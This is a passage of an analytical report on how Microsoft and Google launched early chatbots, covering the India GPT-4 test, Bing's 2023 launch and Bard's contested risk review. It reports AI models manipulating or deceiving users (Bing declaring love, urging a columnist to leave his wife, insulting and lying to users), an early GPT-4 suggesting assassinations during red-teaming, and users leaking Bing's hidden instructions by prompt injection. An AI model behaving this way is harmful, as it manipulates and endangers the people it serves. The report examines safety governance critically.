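There is no good evidence that the DSB objected to the tests, as opposed to not yet having approved or reviewed them. Kokotajlo said Microsoft had not obtained the DSB's approval, Shaw said the DSB had not reviewed the tests beforehand, and Hagey and the New Yorker also describe a missing approval or an incomplete review.

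Madhyamam goes further and reports that OpenAI had advised against the test. It attributes this to the New Yorker, whose passage about India contains no such claim. Madhyamam also reports that nobody told OpenAI's leadership about the test at the time. Both statements could be true if junior staff gave the advice, but without a source for it, it is more credible that OpenAI gave none.

The later approval is harder to assess because only Microsoft has described it. Shaw did not say when the DSB gave it or what it covered. The board may have reviewed the India test afterward and found it acceptable, or it may have approved the public release of early 2023, and Microsoft then treated that approval as covering the test too. In his first statement, Shaw said that a predecessor to the DSB reviewed that release. Kokotajlo's complaint that the DSB did nothing to stop the wider launch fits either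 possibility, since an approval he didn't know about would have looked like inaction to him.

Either way, the approval came too late to protect the people in the test. In October 2023, Microsoft told the British government that such reviews came before a model's first release, and gave GPT-4 as an example. The companies had reviewed GPT-4, but only after some members of the public had received its answers. Microsoft may not have realised this in 2023, since Shaw was still denying it in June 2024.

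### Rosie Campbell's argument about precedent

Rosie Campbell worked from 2021 to 2024 at OpenAI, where she last worked on a team that studied the risks of far more capable AI. Called as a witness by Musk's lawyers in May 2026, she testified that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India before the DSB had evaluated it. TechCrunch does not report how she knew this, and Microsoft had already admitted the central facts. More importantly, she argued why the lapse mattered.

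Campbell said OpenAI needed to "set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", though she did not claim that the model was very dangerous. If people skip a review when little is at stake, a company cannot be confident that they will wait for one when a mistake could be serious. The lapse would therefore matter even if nobody in India was harmed.

Her first premise is reasonable in hindsight. The test was small, and the New Yorker reported that this and other lapses did not cause security crises. But early versions of GPT-4 could give alarming answers. OpenAI had brought in Nathan Labenz to look for faults before release. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, he recalled telling one version that he was a radical who wanted to slow AI down. It suggested assassinating leading figures in the field and named them. A later version, which OpenAI expected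 to refuse dangerous requests, still failed when he asked it how to kill as many people as possible.

Labenz nevertheless told OpenAI that he supported launching GPT-4, because he thought the good would greatly outweigh the harm. His experience therefore partly supports Campbell's judgement but also gives a reason to question it. It is unknown whether Bing's users in India had a version like the ones he tested, or what filters Microsoft had added.

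The forum posts suggest a more ordinary danger, that the chatbot could seriously harm a user who was already in distress. If GPT-4 did write the posted messages, it told a member of the public that nobody would care about or help them, which most people would find merely odd or unpleasant. A company cannot know which users in a public test are in distress, and the DSB had not had the chance to consider the risk.

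The main weakness in saying afterwards that the model was fairly safe is that the people who started the test did not have the DSB's answer, and the review was meant to find out whether the model was safe. They may have made their own checks, though Microsoft has not described any for this test. A harmless outcome is weak evidence that they had good grounds for going ahead.

A reasonable objection to the argument about precedent is that search companies run many small experiments, and a joint board that had to approve every one might slow useful work or start approving them without much thought. Small tests can also help with safety. After the public launch, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said that some of the chatbot's problems would have been "impossible to discover in the lab".

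Scott's point would justify a written exemption for minor tests, with limits on the number of users and the kinds of model. It is a poor defence of the India test, which used an early form of the most capable model the two companies had. It also depends on the testers learning from what goes wrong. On Microsoft's forum, the representative could not tell which product the user meant, and months later Parakhin was unaware of such complaints. If those complaints came from the GPT-4 test, Microsoft exposed users to the model's faults without learning much from them.

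A review might not have prevented those faults. Helen Toner, another former OpenAI director, testified that building AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry" and that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. In 2022 the DSB could have examined the early GPT-4, missed its hostility and let the test proceed. Campbell's argument still holds, because she was defending the habit of submitting to review, but it is less certain how much harm came from skipping this one.

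There is limited evidence that the lapse set a precedent. Altman's disputed statement about GPT-4 Turbo came the following year, so the order of events fits, but no witness has reported anyone citing India as a reason to skip a later review. In the cross-examination that TechCrunch describes, OpenAI's lawyers did not challenge Campbell's account of the test. They had her agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's AI company. That may have damaged Musk's standing as a critic, but it is irrelevant to whether Microsoft should have waited for the DSB.

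## The public launch of Bing's chatbot, February 2023

Microsoft unveiled the new Bing on 7 February 2023 and began giving people on a waiting list access to its chatbot. Within days the chatbot was insulting users, and it told a newspaper columnist that it loved him. Some Microsoft employees had warned in writing about the technology the previous spring, and OpenAI reportedly advised Microsoft to take more time.

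### Objections inside Microsoft

Around May 2022, ethicists and other Microsoft employees wrote several documents about the technology behind a planned chatbot. They feared it could flood Facebook groups with disinformation, weaken people's critical thinking and erode the factual basis of modern society, according to the Times report in Communications Today. The reporters drew on internal documents as well as interviews, which is better evidence than an employee's memory. But the article sums up the warnings in one sentence and doesn't say who received them or whether anyone had to reply, and there is no sign that they had any formal force.

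The date also limits what the employees could have known. Natasha Crampton says in Microsoft's *Seven things to know about Responsible AI* that the company received a new model from OpenAI in the summer of 2022. If the Times has the month right, the employees were probably writing before Microsoft had GPT-4, so their concerns were about language models in general. They predicted what the technology might do to society, and an executive could have agreed with all of their predictions without finding a specific problem for the engineers to fix before launch.

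Some employees also argued that a search engine was a particularly bad place for a chatbot that sometimes got its facts wrong. The Times attributed this to one unnamed person with direct knowledge of the conversations, and did not connect the argument to any formal review. The argument is a good one, because people use a search engine to look things up and so are more likely to believe a false answer there than in a program they opened for fun. Microsoft thought search would help by giving the chatbot reliable results to work from. Both sides could be right, since search results can make errors rarer while also making people less inclined to check for them.

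A third complaint, according to three people involved in the work, was that ethics specialists on the chatbot project could not get answers about what data OpenAI had used to train its model. Knowing what a model was trained on helps reviewers anticipate which prejudices or private details it might repeat. Crampton replied that "key people" had access to the training data, which may be true even if the ethicists were not among those people. Of the objections inside Microsoft, this one had the firmest basis in company policy, because transparency was one of Microsoft's AI principles. No one has reported that leaving such questions unanswered could delay the product.

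### Nadella's decision and the first tests

In the summer of 2022, Satya Nadella tried OpenAI's new model by asking it to translate the Persian poet Rumi into Urdu and then write the result in English characters. He later said that it "worked like a charm", and he decided that summer that the technology was ready. Translating a poem shows a model's capabilities but little about how it will respond to a user who argues with it. It is unclear what other evidence Nadella relied on.

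Microsoft's specialists were also testing the model that summer. Hanna Wallach, a researcher at the company, describes their work in the Microsoft Research podcast *AI Frontiers with Hanna Wallach*. Aether, a Microsoft committee on AI and ethics, rapidly evaluated an early GPT-4 and found it far more fluent than GPT-3 and better at reasoning. But many of GPT-3's risks remained or had grown, and there were new ones. The model could stereotype people, invent facts and write highly persuasive text. Wallach said the evaluation was only a starting point for longer work.

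A couple of months later she learned that Microsoft was building GPT-4 into Bing, and the company asked her to lead research on harmful content in the chatbot. By her account, then, Microsoft had started on the product before it began the main effort to measure this kind of harm. Her job was to make the chatbot safer, not to decide whether to launch it.

Wallach's team first defined the harms it was looking for and wrote templates for questions likely to provoke them. One template was a question about how to convince a sister that dating a certain kind of person was wrong, and the team filled in the blanks with different groups and accusations. The researchers collected the chatbot's replies and judged whether they were harmful. To judge replies at scale, they rewrote their instructions for human judges so that GPT-4 could apply them, and revised the wording until GPT-4's judgments matched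 the human experts' often enough. Microsoft also used a program to simulate a user, to produce whole conversations instead of single replies.

This method can estimate how often a chatbot produces a known kind of harm, whereas a tester who provokes one bad reply learns only that such a reply is possible. But someone has to think of the harm first. Wallach's examples are prejudiced claims about groups of people. Testing whether a chatbot professes love to users or insults them would require separate templates.

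### The breakup of the Ethics and Society team

While this testing was under way, Microsoft dispersed most of its Ethics and Society team, another group that advised on such products. The team had about 30 members at its largest, in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. They had created a role-playing game, Judgment Call, in which designers imagined the harm a product might do. A reorganisation in October 2022 left the team with about seven people, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*.

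Platformer obtained a recording of the meeting at which John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, explained the change. He said that Nadella and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, were applying "very very high" pressure to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. An employee asked him to reconsider, citing the harm that Microsoft's products had done to society. Montgomery replied that he didn't think he would, because the pressures were still the same.

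The recording is among the best evidence in this episode because it captures an executive explaining the pressure at the time, rather than recalling it later. The reorganisation came before ChatGPT appeared on 30 November, so Microsoft was already in a hurry, probably because it hoped to take market share from Google. When it relaunched Bing, Microsoft told investors that each percentage point of the search market it won would bring in $2 billion a year.

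Montgomery said the team was "evolving" and would do more of its work inside product teams. There is a reasonable case for that, since an ethicist who works with the engineers can influence a design early. Crampton later defended the team's closure on similar grounds, writing that "a single team or a single discipline" would not have met the company's objectives, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft has a new way to keep ChatGPT ethical*. But specialists spread across product teams may find it harder to object together, especially when their colleagues are working to a launch date.

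Even before the cut, product teams could decline the group's advice. In 2022 the group wrote a memo about Bing Image Creator, which uses OpenAI's technology to make pictures from written descriptions. The group's tests showed that a prompt with an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, could produce images almost indistinguishable from the artist's own. The group suggested blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace that would sell an artist's work when someone searched for it. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft adopted neither idea before it launched the tool in test countries. Microsoft said it had modified the tool to address the memo's concerns, so it may have accepted the criticism and chosen other remedies.

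The few people left on the team joined daily meetings with the group racing to finish the Bing chatbot. In December Montgomery told them by email that their work was still vital. On 6 March 2023 he told them on a video call that Microsoft was eliminating the team (the Times puts this in mid-March). The company was cutting 10,000 jobs at the time and said it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI over the previous six years. The March layoffs came after the launch, but the October cut could have affected it, as those who remained said there were too few of them to carry out their plans.

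### OpenAI's warning

The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had also urged caution. Many outlets repeated the story, but all relied on the Journal, whose sources were unnamed. HKCERT's *Microsoft launched Bing chatbot despite OpenAI warning it wasn't ready*, a copy of an Ars Technica article, gives the most detail. OpenAI reportedly warned that it was dangerous to rush its technology into Bing without more training, and suggested that Microsoft move more slowly. One of its main worries was that the chatbot would give inaccurate or unhinged replies. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* dates the warning to early 2023, at most about five weeks before the launch.

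OpenAI knew the model better than anyone, but it also stood to gain from a slower Bing rollout. In *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about Bing’s bizarre AI responses*, Tom Warren describes two companies that both supported each other and competed. OpenAI had also been less patient with its own chatbot, which it launched after giving Microsoft only a few weeks' notice. Microsoft's executives may therefore have had reasons to discount OpenAI's warning, though this doesn't make the warning wrong.

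As reported, the warning was nonbinding advice from a supplier to its customer. The companies' joint review apparently reached the opposite conclusion, since Microsoft says a predecessor to the DSB approved the release. It is odd that OpenAI urged delay while a body it shared with Microsoft approved the launch. People at OpenAI may have disagreed with one another, or Microsoft may have added safeguards that satisfied the reviewers. The Journal's story, as other outlets relay it, does not mention the joint review.

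The evidence shows only that Microsoft launched despite OpenAI's warning, which it may have considered and rejected. The harshest headline, TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing*, goes further than that. Microsoft's employees were divided about the timing. According to Thurrott's *Report Details Internal Conflicts Over Microsoft’s AI Push*, another summary of the Journal's story, some worried that ChatGPT would overshadow Bing and thought Microsoft should wait and learn from how people used ChatGPT. Microsoft launched ten weeks after ChatGPT, so it had some time to learn from OpenAI's experience, but ChatGPT ran on an older model and could not show how GPT-4 would behave.

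### Bing's behaviour and the fixes

Microsoft had built its chatbot to answer questions from search results. With each new question, the model received the top results, the recent conversation and hidden instructions that Microsoft called the metaprompt. At first Microsoft did not limit the length of conversations.

On 14 February Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, talked with the chatbot for two hours. It told him it was in love with him and tried to persuade him that he was unhappily married and should leave his wife. He came away "deeply unsettled", as Mollman reported in *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing* (2023). Roose admitted that he had been trying to push the chatbot out of its comfort zone.

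The chatbot was more hostile to other users. Tom Warren wrote that it insulted people, lied to them, sulked and claimed to identify its enemies. It told a reporter from Digital Trends that it wanted to be human. Users also tricked it into revealing confidential information with prompt injection, which means writing a message that makes the model disregard its instructions.

Microsoft first explained the chatbot's behavior about a week after the launch, in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*. The Bing team wrote that in conversations of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies outside its "designed tone". The team suggested that long exchanges could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that it sometimes copied the user's tone. This fits how the system worked, because the model received the recent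 conversation with every new message. Once an exchange turned emotional or hostile, the model had more text of that kind to imitate.

Microsoft's main remedy was to limit conversations to five turns, counting a question and its reply as one turn. It introduced the limit on 17 February, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023). After the fifth turn, the user had to clear the conversation and start again. Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* that most people found their answer within five turns and only about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages.

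Users complained about losing longer chats, and Microsoft started raising the limits the following week, as it announced in *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions*. Further increases followed, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft tests the daily turn limit of Bing Chat once again* (2023) and Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023).

| Date in 2023 | Turns per conversation | Turns per day | Source |
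|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February | No limit | No limit | Windows Central |
| 17 February | 5 | 50 | Microsoft |
| Week of 20 February | 6 | 60 | Microsoft |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 | Digital Trends |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 | Digital Trends |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 | Windows Central |

Microsoft also added a counter that showed how many turns were left, and a choice between precise, balanced and creative replies. On 4 May it removed the waiting list and opened the chatbot to anyone with a Microsoft account. Tom Warren wrote in June that it had taken months of work before people could again have a long conversation without an unexpected outburst from the chatbot, and that it still often got things wrong.

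### Sam Schillace's email

In March 2023 Sam Schillace, a technology executive at Microsoft, wrote in an internal email seen by the Times that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" at that moment to worry about things the company could fix later. He argued that the first company to introduce a new kind of product wins in the long run, and that its lead is sometimes only weeks.

Schillace wrote the email after the Bing launch, so it is weak evidence of the reasoning behind it. The Times does not say who received the email or whether Schillace had any part in the decision. By March Microsoft had released a chatbot with an embarrassing fault, put a limit on it ten days later and carried on, and Schillace may have been drawing a lesson from that experience. Montgomery's remarks of October 2022 are much better evidence of what executives wanted before the launch.

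The email also does not specify which problems count as fixable. Microsoft could change the software within days, but it could not undo a conversation that had already frightened a user or find everyone who had believed a false answer.

### Which fears came true

The people who opposed putting a chatbot into a search engine were right about its errors. Microsoft acknowledged in the first week after launch that the chatbot struggled with live sports scores, and it planned to send the model four times as much source material for questions about figures in financial reports. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), the company's own evaluations had shown by April that unsupported statements might be more common in answers about calculations, company earnings, exact dates and prices. People routinely look these up. How much harm the errors did is less certain, because Microsoft provided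 links to the chatbot's sources and nobody has established how often users followed them.

OpenAI's reported warning proved the most accurate, since it covered both the false answers and the strange ones. It is also the only known objection from before the launch that anticipated anything like the conversation with Roose. However, the Journal published it four months after the launch, and its sources may have remembered the advice as more accurate than it was.

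The predictions of May 2022 are harder to judge, because the early months of Bing's chatbot neither confirm nor refute them. Accounts of the launch do not describe the chatbot flooding Facebook groups with disinformation, but the employees were warning about the technology in general, and anyone wanting to mass-produce false posts could have used other programs. A decline in critical thinking or in society's shared facts would take years to appear and would be very difficult to trace to one product.

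After the launch, the Ethics and Society team documented its concerns about dependence and about users mistaking the chatbot for a person. The Times calls these concerns "lingering", which may mean that the team had raised them earlier, but no earlier record confirms this, so they should not count as predictions of what happened in February.

Roose's experience suggests that the worry about mistaking the chatbot for a person was also slightly misplaced, since he knew he was talking to a machine and the conversation still disturbed him. Microsoft told users they were dealing with AI, which is a sensible precaution against deception but does little about this kind of distress. The team had pointed out that the chatbot called itself "I" and used emojis. In April, weeks after laying off the team, Microsoft published a sample reply in which the chatbot congratulated a user on an anniversary and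 added, "I hope you have a wonderful trip!"

No one at Microsoft is reported to have warned that the chatbot would profess love to users or turn hostile in long conversations, which became its most notorious faults. Still, Microsoft had good reason to expect that people would play with the chatbot and try to provoke it. Chatbots such as Character.AI already existed for social entertainment, and years earlier Microsoft had to withdraw its own chatbot, Tay, after users goaded it into racist replies. But the Bing team wrote that it had not "fully envisioned" people using its chatbot for social entertainment.

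### Microsoft's defence

Microsoft says it prepared carefully and knew that some problems would remain. It began studying GPT-4 in late summer 2022 and, with OpenAI, tried to make the model produce harmful replies. Specialists then attacked the Bing chatbot itself in several rounds before the preview. Crampton told the Times that experts across the company worked on Bing, and Microsoft's April account lists its Office of Responsible AI, engineers, Microsoft Research and the Aether committee. Nadella told Wired in June that he had not launched the chatbot on the day he first saw GPT-4, because Microsoft first had "to build a safety harness".

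Microsoft had safeguards in place. It based answers on search results and linked to the sources, so users could check the answers. It used classifiers to flag harmful questions and replies, and the system could withhold a reply, change the subject or send the user to ordinary search results. Microsoft also gave the model hidden instructions on how to behave. Users had to sign in, which made it easier to act against abusers.

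Most of these measures targeted false statements or recognisably harmful content, such as hate speech and encouragement of self-harm. A declaration of love contains no banned subject and no claim that a search result could correct, so the safeguards could have worked as designed in the conversation with Roose and still missed what was wrong with it.

Microsoft also points to its staged release, which Crampton said the company chose because it "knew there would be new challenges". But the release was large from the start, with testers in more than 169 countries within a week. By 4 May, when the waiting list ended, users had held more than half a billion chats, according to Microsoft (2023), an average of over five million a day.

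The company's most important claim is that testers could not have found some of these faults. The Bing team wrote that long, intricate conversations were "not something we would typically find with internal testing". Nadella said that developers have to align a model, or make it behave as people intend, "in the world and not in some simulation". The claim is partly true, since only real users could have told Microsoft how much they disliked a five-turn limit.

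The claim is much weaker for the fault that caused the most trouble. Microsoft itself said problems could begin after 15 questions, which a tester can ask in an afternoon. Very long conversations may have been rare among ordinary users, but testers could have held them on purpose. Roose found the fault in two hours by pressing the chatbot to see where it would fail, as a company's own testers are supposed to do.

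Users in India had begun complaining about Sydney's hostility eleven weeks before the launch. If they were talking to GPT-4, Microsoft had already run the kind of public trial that Scott and Nadella describe, and had failed to learn from it. If they were talking to an older model, the Bing team could still have checked whether the new one had the same fault.

Microsoft could have acted on those complaints without cancelling the launch or delaying it for long. It could have opened the preview with a limit of five turns and raised the limit as the chatbot improved, as it did from 17 February onwards.

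## The launch of Google's Bard, March 2023

Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to some users on 21 March 2023, six weeks after Microsoft unveiled the new Bing. Two Google reviewers had assessed the product itself, whereas the Microsoft employees who wrote warnings in 2022 had been worried about language models in general. According to people familiar with the process, the Google reviewers recommended against releasing Bard. Their manager changed their report before passing it to the executives who made the decision. She says she corrected the report and added to it, while the people who described her changes to journalists say she weakened it.

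### The code red and Walker's message

In December 2022, shortly after ChatGPT's release, Google's management declared a "code red". Business Insider's *Google's management has reportedly issued a 'code red'* (2022), relaying a New York Times story, said that ChatGPT had raised concerns about the future of Google's search engine and that Pichai had moved some teams to AI products. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had taken little part in running the company for years, came back to help, according to The New York Times' *Google C.E.O. Sundar Pichai on the A.I. Moment* (2023).

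Pichai denies that he declared the emergency. He told the newspaper's podcast in March 2023 that other people had probably sent emails about a code red, but "did I issue a code red? No," as Search Engine Journal quoted him. His denial is only about who used the phrase. Google did set up a fast-track review process to get AI projects out sooner. A company presentation that the Times saw called the process "Green Lane" and proposed to "recalibrate" how much risk Google would accept and to have teams building AI do some of their own reviews. The presentation is good evidence that Google changed its review on purpose, because the company wrote it for its own use, before it had a launch to defend.

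Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, told the senior executives on the Advanced Technology Review Council that Pichai was pushing hard to release Google's AI and that they should fast-track it. Jen Gennai, who led the Responsible Innovation group, was at the meeting and described it to her staff. In a recording that the Times reviewed, she quoted Walker as saying "This is the company priority" and "What are your concerns? Let's get in line," according to Communications Today.

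The recording proves what Gennai told her staff, but it is only second-hand evidence of what Walker said, and she may have condensed his words. Walker did ask for concerns, but he asked after telling the council what the company had decided to do, so an executive with a serious objection would have been opposing the chief executive as well as a project team. By Gennai's account, some of those present said they would maintain safety standards. The message seems to have been blunter further down the company. Current and former workers told Bloomberg, in the article carried by Insurance Journal, that managers had instructed safety and ethics staff not to get in the way of the generative AI tools or try to kill them.

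In October 2023 Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran Google's search business, testified in the federal antitrust case against the company. He said that Google had thought it "not quite yet responsible" to put the technology in front of users because of concerns about "factuality and toxicity". The Justice Department argued that Google had held back to protect its search monopoly, and that its speed after Microsoft entered the race proved this (Alba and Nylen, 2023, *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance*).

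Both sides had an interest in having their account believed, but Raghavan's explanation is awkward for Google because employees who tested Bard in early 2023 were still easily finding false answers.

### The readiness scores

Gennai met her group in December to discuss how the faster pace would affect the scores Google used to judge whether a product was ready. Child safety would stay at 100 percent, but for fairness, or reducing bias, she thought 99 percent might no longer be necessary. "We might be at 80, 85 percent, or something," she said, according to Insurance Journal.

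Bloomberg did not explain how Google calculated the scores, so 80 percent does not necessarily mean that one answer in five was biased. The figure could be the share of test questions that a product handled acceptably, or the share of required checks that its engineers had completed. Gennai was also speaking loosely, and it is unclear whether her figures became a rule. Bloomberg did not report Bard's scores.

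There is a fair argument for treating the two categories differently, because people broadly agree on what a chatbot must never say to a child but disagree about what counts as bias. A company that insisted on near-perfection on bias might never release anything. The timing is harder to defend, because Gennai's stated reason for compromise was that Google needed to release products faster, and she did not claim that anyone had found the old standard mistaken.

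The people who later tried Bard were most alarmed by false advice that could get someone killed, which neither child safety nor fairness covers. Google may have scored accuracy separately, but the reporting on Gennai's meeting includes no figure for it.

### The announcement and the staff test

Pichai announced Bard on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft's Bing event. Only "trusted testers" could use it at first, and a wider launch was to follow "in the coming weeks", according to VKTR. Business Today's *'Things can go wrong'* (2023) recalled a factual error in the demonstration. Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken years earlier. Google had chosen this example itself and could have checked it with an ordinary search.

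Google employees complained that the company had rushed Bard's announcement, and they blamed Pichai, according to Android Authority's *Google employees are apparently very unhappy with Bard and Sundar Pichai* (2023). John Hennessy, chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, partly supported their view when he said at a conference that Google had hesitated to turn the technology into a product because "it didn't think it was really ready for a product yet". He did praise it as a demonstration. ITPro's *Google’s latest warning over generative AI shows that ChatGPT has it cornered* noted that outsiders had expected a release in May.

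The following week Pichai asked every employee to spend two to four hours testing Bard, Business Insider reported. By launch day 80,000 employees had taken part, according to a Pichai memo printed by Business Today, and Google had invited 10,000 trusted testers from various backgrounds. If each employee spent the minimum two hours, they tested Bard for 160,000 hours in total, more than a review team could have managed.

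Bloomberg saw screenshots of an internal discussion in which Google employees criticized Bard before its release. One employee called it "a pathological liar" and another called it "cringe-worthy". One wrote that its suggestions for landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and another said that its answers on scuba diving would probably cause "serious injury or death". Anyone on the Bard team could have checked these complaints by repeating the questions.

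In February one employee wrote to an internal group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." According to Insurance Journal, nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many of them agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong, but the article doesn't say how many. Dissatisfied testers are more likely to post than contented ones. Some employees told Bloomberg that Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors.

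By early March the executive in charge of Bard had reassured employees that it was "a collaborative A.I. service" and "not search" (Mollman, 2023, *Google's head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees*). This partly answered the complaints about accuracy, since people expect less precision from a tool for drafting and brainstorming than from a search engine. But someone who wants to know how to dive safely will probably ask whichever tool is open. Google also said around the time of Bard's launch that it would soon add generative AI to its search engine, so the distinction would not last.

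### The risk evaluation

Gennai's group had already recorded that chatbots could give false information, hurt users who became attached to them, and enable "tech-facilitated violence", such as mass harassment online. In March 2023 two of her reviewers submitted an evaluation of Bard. Accounts of what happened to the evaluation next come from two people who spoke to the Times, people familiar with the matter who spoke to Bloomberg, and Gennai's replies.

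| Question | Unnamed people | Gennai |
|---|---|---|
| What did the reviewers advise? | Blocking the release, because Bard was not ready despite its safeguards | They were not supposed to advise on whether to proceed, because Bard was an experiment |
| What did she change? | She removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks | She "corrected inaccurate assumptions" and added risks and harms |
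| Who decided to launch? | She overruled the evaluation | A group of senior leaders in product, research and business |

Both sides accept that the reviewers submitted an evaluation, that Gennai changed it and that Google launched Bard soon afterwards. Gennai also comes close to conceding that she removed the recommendation. In her reply to the Times, she explained why such advice did not belong in the document, and neither the Times nor Bloomberg reported her denying that the reviewers had given it or that she had removed it.

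The main dispute is about severity, and both accounts may be accurate. Suppose the reviewers had listed five risks and rated two of them as severe. If an editor had lowered those two ratings and added three milder risks, the list would have been longer but less worrying. Her claim that she had added risks and the reviewers' complaint that she had played theirs down would both be true.

Whether Gennai was right to correct the reviewers depends on what the "inaccurate assumptions" were. If they had assumed that Google would open Bard to everyone at once, they would have overestimated how many people it could hurt, and she would have been right to correct them. Her correction would be much harder to justify if the assumption was that a false answer about diving could kill someone. Only a comparison of the document the reviewers submitted with the version Gennai passed on could settle this.

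Even that comparison would not show what the senior leaders knew. Gennai told Bloomberg that she "escalated the resulting analysis" to them, which suggests that they received her version, but someone might still have told them in conversation that two reviewers wanted to stop the launch. Neither article names the leaders. Without an account from one of them or a record of their meeting, it is impossible to say whether they rejected the recommendation or never heard it.

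Bloomberg wrote that Gennai "overruled" the evaluation, whereas the Times described her altering it. The difference affects what kind of failure this was. An executive who overrules a reviewer takes responsibility for rejecting advice that remains on file. If Gennai removed the advice and Google's leaders never learned of it, they did not overrule anybody, and they approved Bard with a false idea of what the company's reviewers thought.

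Gennai's defence has some merit. Managers routinely edit their staff's drafts, and a company can reasonably ask one group to describe the risks and another to weigh them against the benefits. Her account has at least been consistent, since she told both Bloomberg and Business Insider that she had added to the reviewers' list and escalated it.

It is less clear that the reviewers should have known about the limit on their role. Before Bard, their group had sometimes blocked projects that it thought would breach Google's AI Principles. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* (Dave, 2024) reports that the group had stopped the release of image generators, and of voice synthesis algorithms that people could have used to make deepfakes. A reviewer who knew that history would naturally think they were allowed to conclude that a product should not be released. Gennai may have been applying an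 existing rule about experiments, but she did not cite one in the replies that the Times and Bloomberg published.

The sources on the other side also have weaknesses. The people who spoke to Bloomberg may be the same two who spoke to the Times, so the two articles don't necessarily corroborate each other. They may have been the reviewers, who would know exactly what they had written but would also have had reason to resent the changes. Still, the reporting is more precise than most of what is known about Bing's launch, because it describes a particular document, the people who wrote it and the changes their manager made.

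### Reviewers and testers

The two reviewers and the employees who complained about Bard in internal messages had different roles. Google had assigned the reviewers to assess whether products met its AI Principles. They wrote a formal evaluation, which the company had to act on, if only by passing it to senior leaders. The employees were volunteer testers from across the company. Pichai had asked them, in a memo quoted by VKTR, to "pressure test Bard and make the product better" and to help "get it ready for launch". He had not asked them whether it should launch, so Google broke no procedure when it disregarded the message begging it not to launch Bard.

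The testers' complaints are nonetheless the more useful evidence about Bard itself, because reporters saw the messages. The reviewers' evaluation is known only through people's descriptions of it, which include no examples of what Bard got wrong. The two groups seem to have had the same main worry, since the Times wrote that the reviewers thought Bard produced inaccurate and dangerous statements. The reviewers could have used the testers' findings, as the staff test began in February and they submitted their evaluation in March, but it is not known whether they did.

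Employees had also found it harder to object openly. Saying it wanted to reduce toxicity, Google had imposed community guidelines on mailing lists and internal channels where people used to air their doubts. Several employees told Bloomberg they saw this as policing speech, and staff who worked on ethics said speaking up had become futile. Dissent could still spread inside Google (one blunt message got nearly 7,000 views), but it had no clear route to the people deciding on the launch.

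### What the word "experiment" changed

*Try Bard and share your feedback* (Hsiao and Collins, 2023), Google's launch post, described Bard as "an early experiment", and some of the limits on its release fit that description. Only people in the United States and Britain could sign up, and they had to wait for an invitation. Google also kept Bard out of its search engine and office software (9to5Google, 2023). A fault in Bard could therefore reach far fewer people than the same fault in Google Assistant, where the developers of LaMDA, an earlier chatbot, had wanted to put their work.

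Google limited the number of exchanges in a Bard conversation from the first day, a safeguard Microsoft had adopted only after Bing's chatbot started insulting people. The site also warned users with a bright blue "Experiment" label on its logo and a line under the input box saying that Bard might display "inaccurate or offensive information", according to *Google’s answer to ChatGPT, Google Bard, is out* (2023). The launch post even included one of Bard's mistakes, a wrong scientific name for a houseplant, which ChannelNews' *Google Cautiously Opens Access To ChatGPT Rival Bard* quoted.

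These warnings were honest, but they were too general to help users tell which answers were false. Someone who knows the Latin names of houseplants would spot the error without a warning. A novice diver who can't recognize a bad answer about decompression would either trust it or stop using Bard for such questions. Bard's "Google it" button was more practical because it let users check an answer with an ordinary search, but they had to doubt the answer first.

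Pichai also presented Google's choice of model as a precaution. Bard started on a small version of LaMDA, and he said Google was deliberately waiting to connect it to more capable models. The Decoder pointed out that small models are also cheaper to run, which matters when a company may have to answer hundreds of millions of questions a day. A weaker model may be less able to do sophisticated harm, but there is no reason to expect it to be more truthful.

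The precaution was also short-lived. By the time Pichai's interview came out, ten days after the launch, Bard was already running a new version that was better at logic and mathematics. The reviewers had evaluated an earlier version, and it isn't known whether Gennai's group looked at the new one. A review done before launch soon goes out of date if the company keeps replacing the model.

There is fairly strong evidence that the label lowered Google's standard, whether or not it made Bard safer. Unnamed employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders had decided by December that the public might forgive the faults of new products if the company called them experiments. Gennai supported this account on the record, saying that because Bard was an experiment, reviewers were not supposed to advise on whether to proceed. The label therefore affected Google's internal review as well as what users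 saw, and it removed the one recommendation that could have stopped the launch.

Google says it chose a limited experiment because of the internal debates over chatbots. If so, the objectors influenced how Google launched Bard, though they failed to stop the launch. The long dispute that began with the chatbot Meena may have had that influence. If the employees are right about the date of the March evaluation, however, it came too late to do so, because Google had already been planning for about three months to call its new products experiments.

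A scientist running an experiment normally decides beforehand what result would end it. In his launch-day memo to employees, Pichai welcomed feedback and promised improvements, but did not mention any result that would make Google withdraw Bard. Google also kept calling Bard an experiment long after relaxing the restrictions. In October 2023, after Bard had reached the European Union, *An overview of Bard* (Manyika and Hsiao, 2023) still called it "an early experiment". By then the word described how finished the product was, and no longer indicated how many people were exposed to it.

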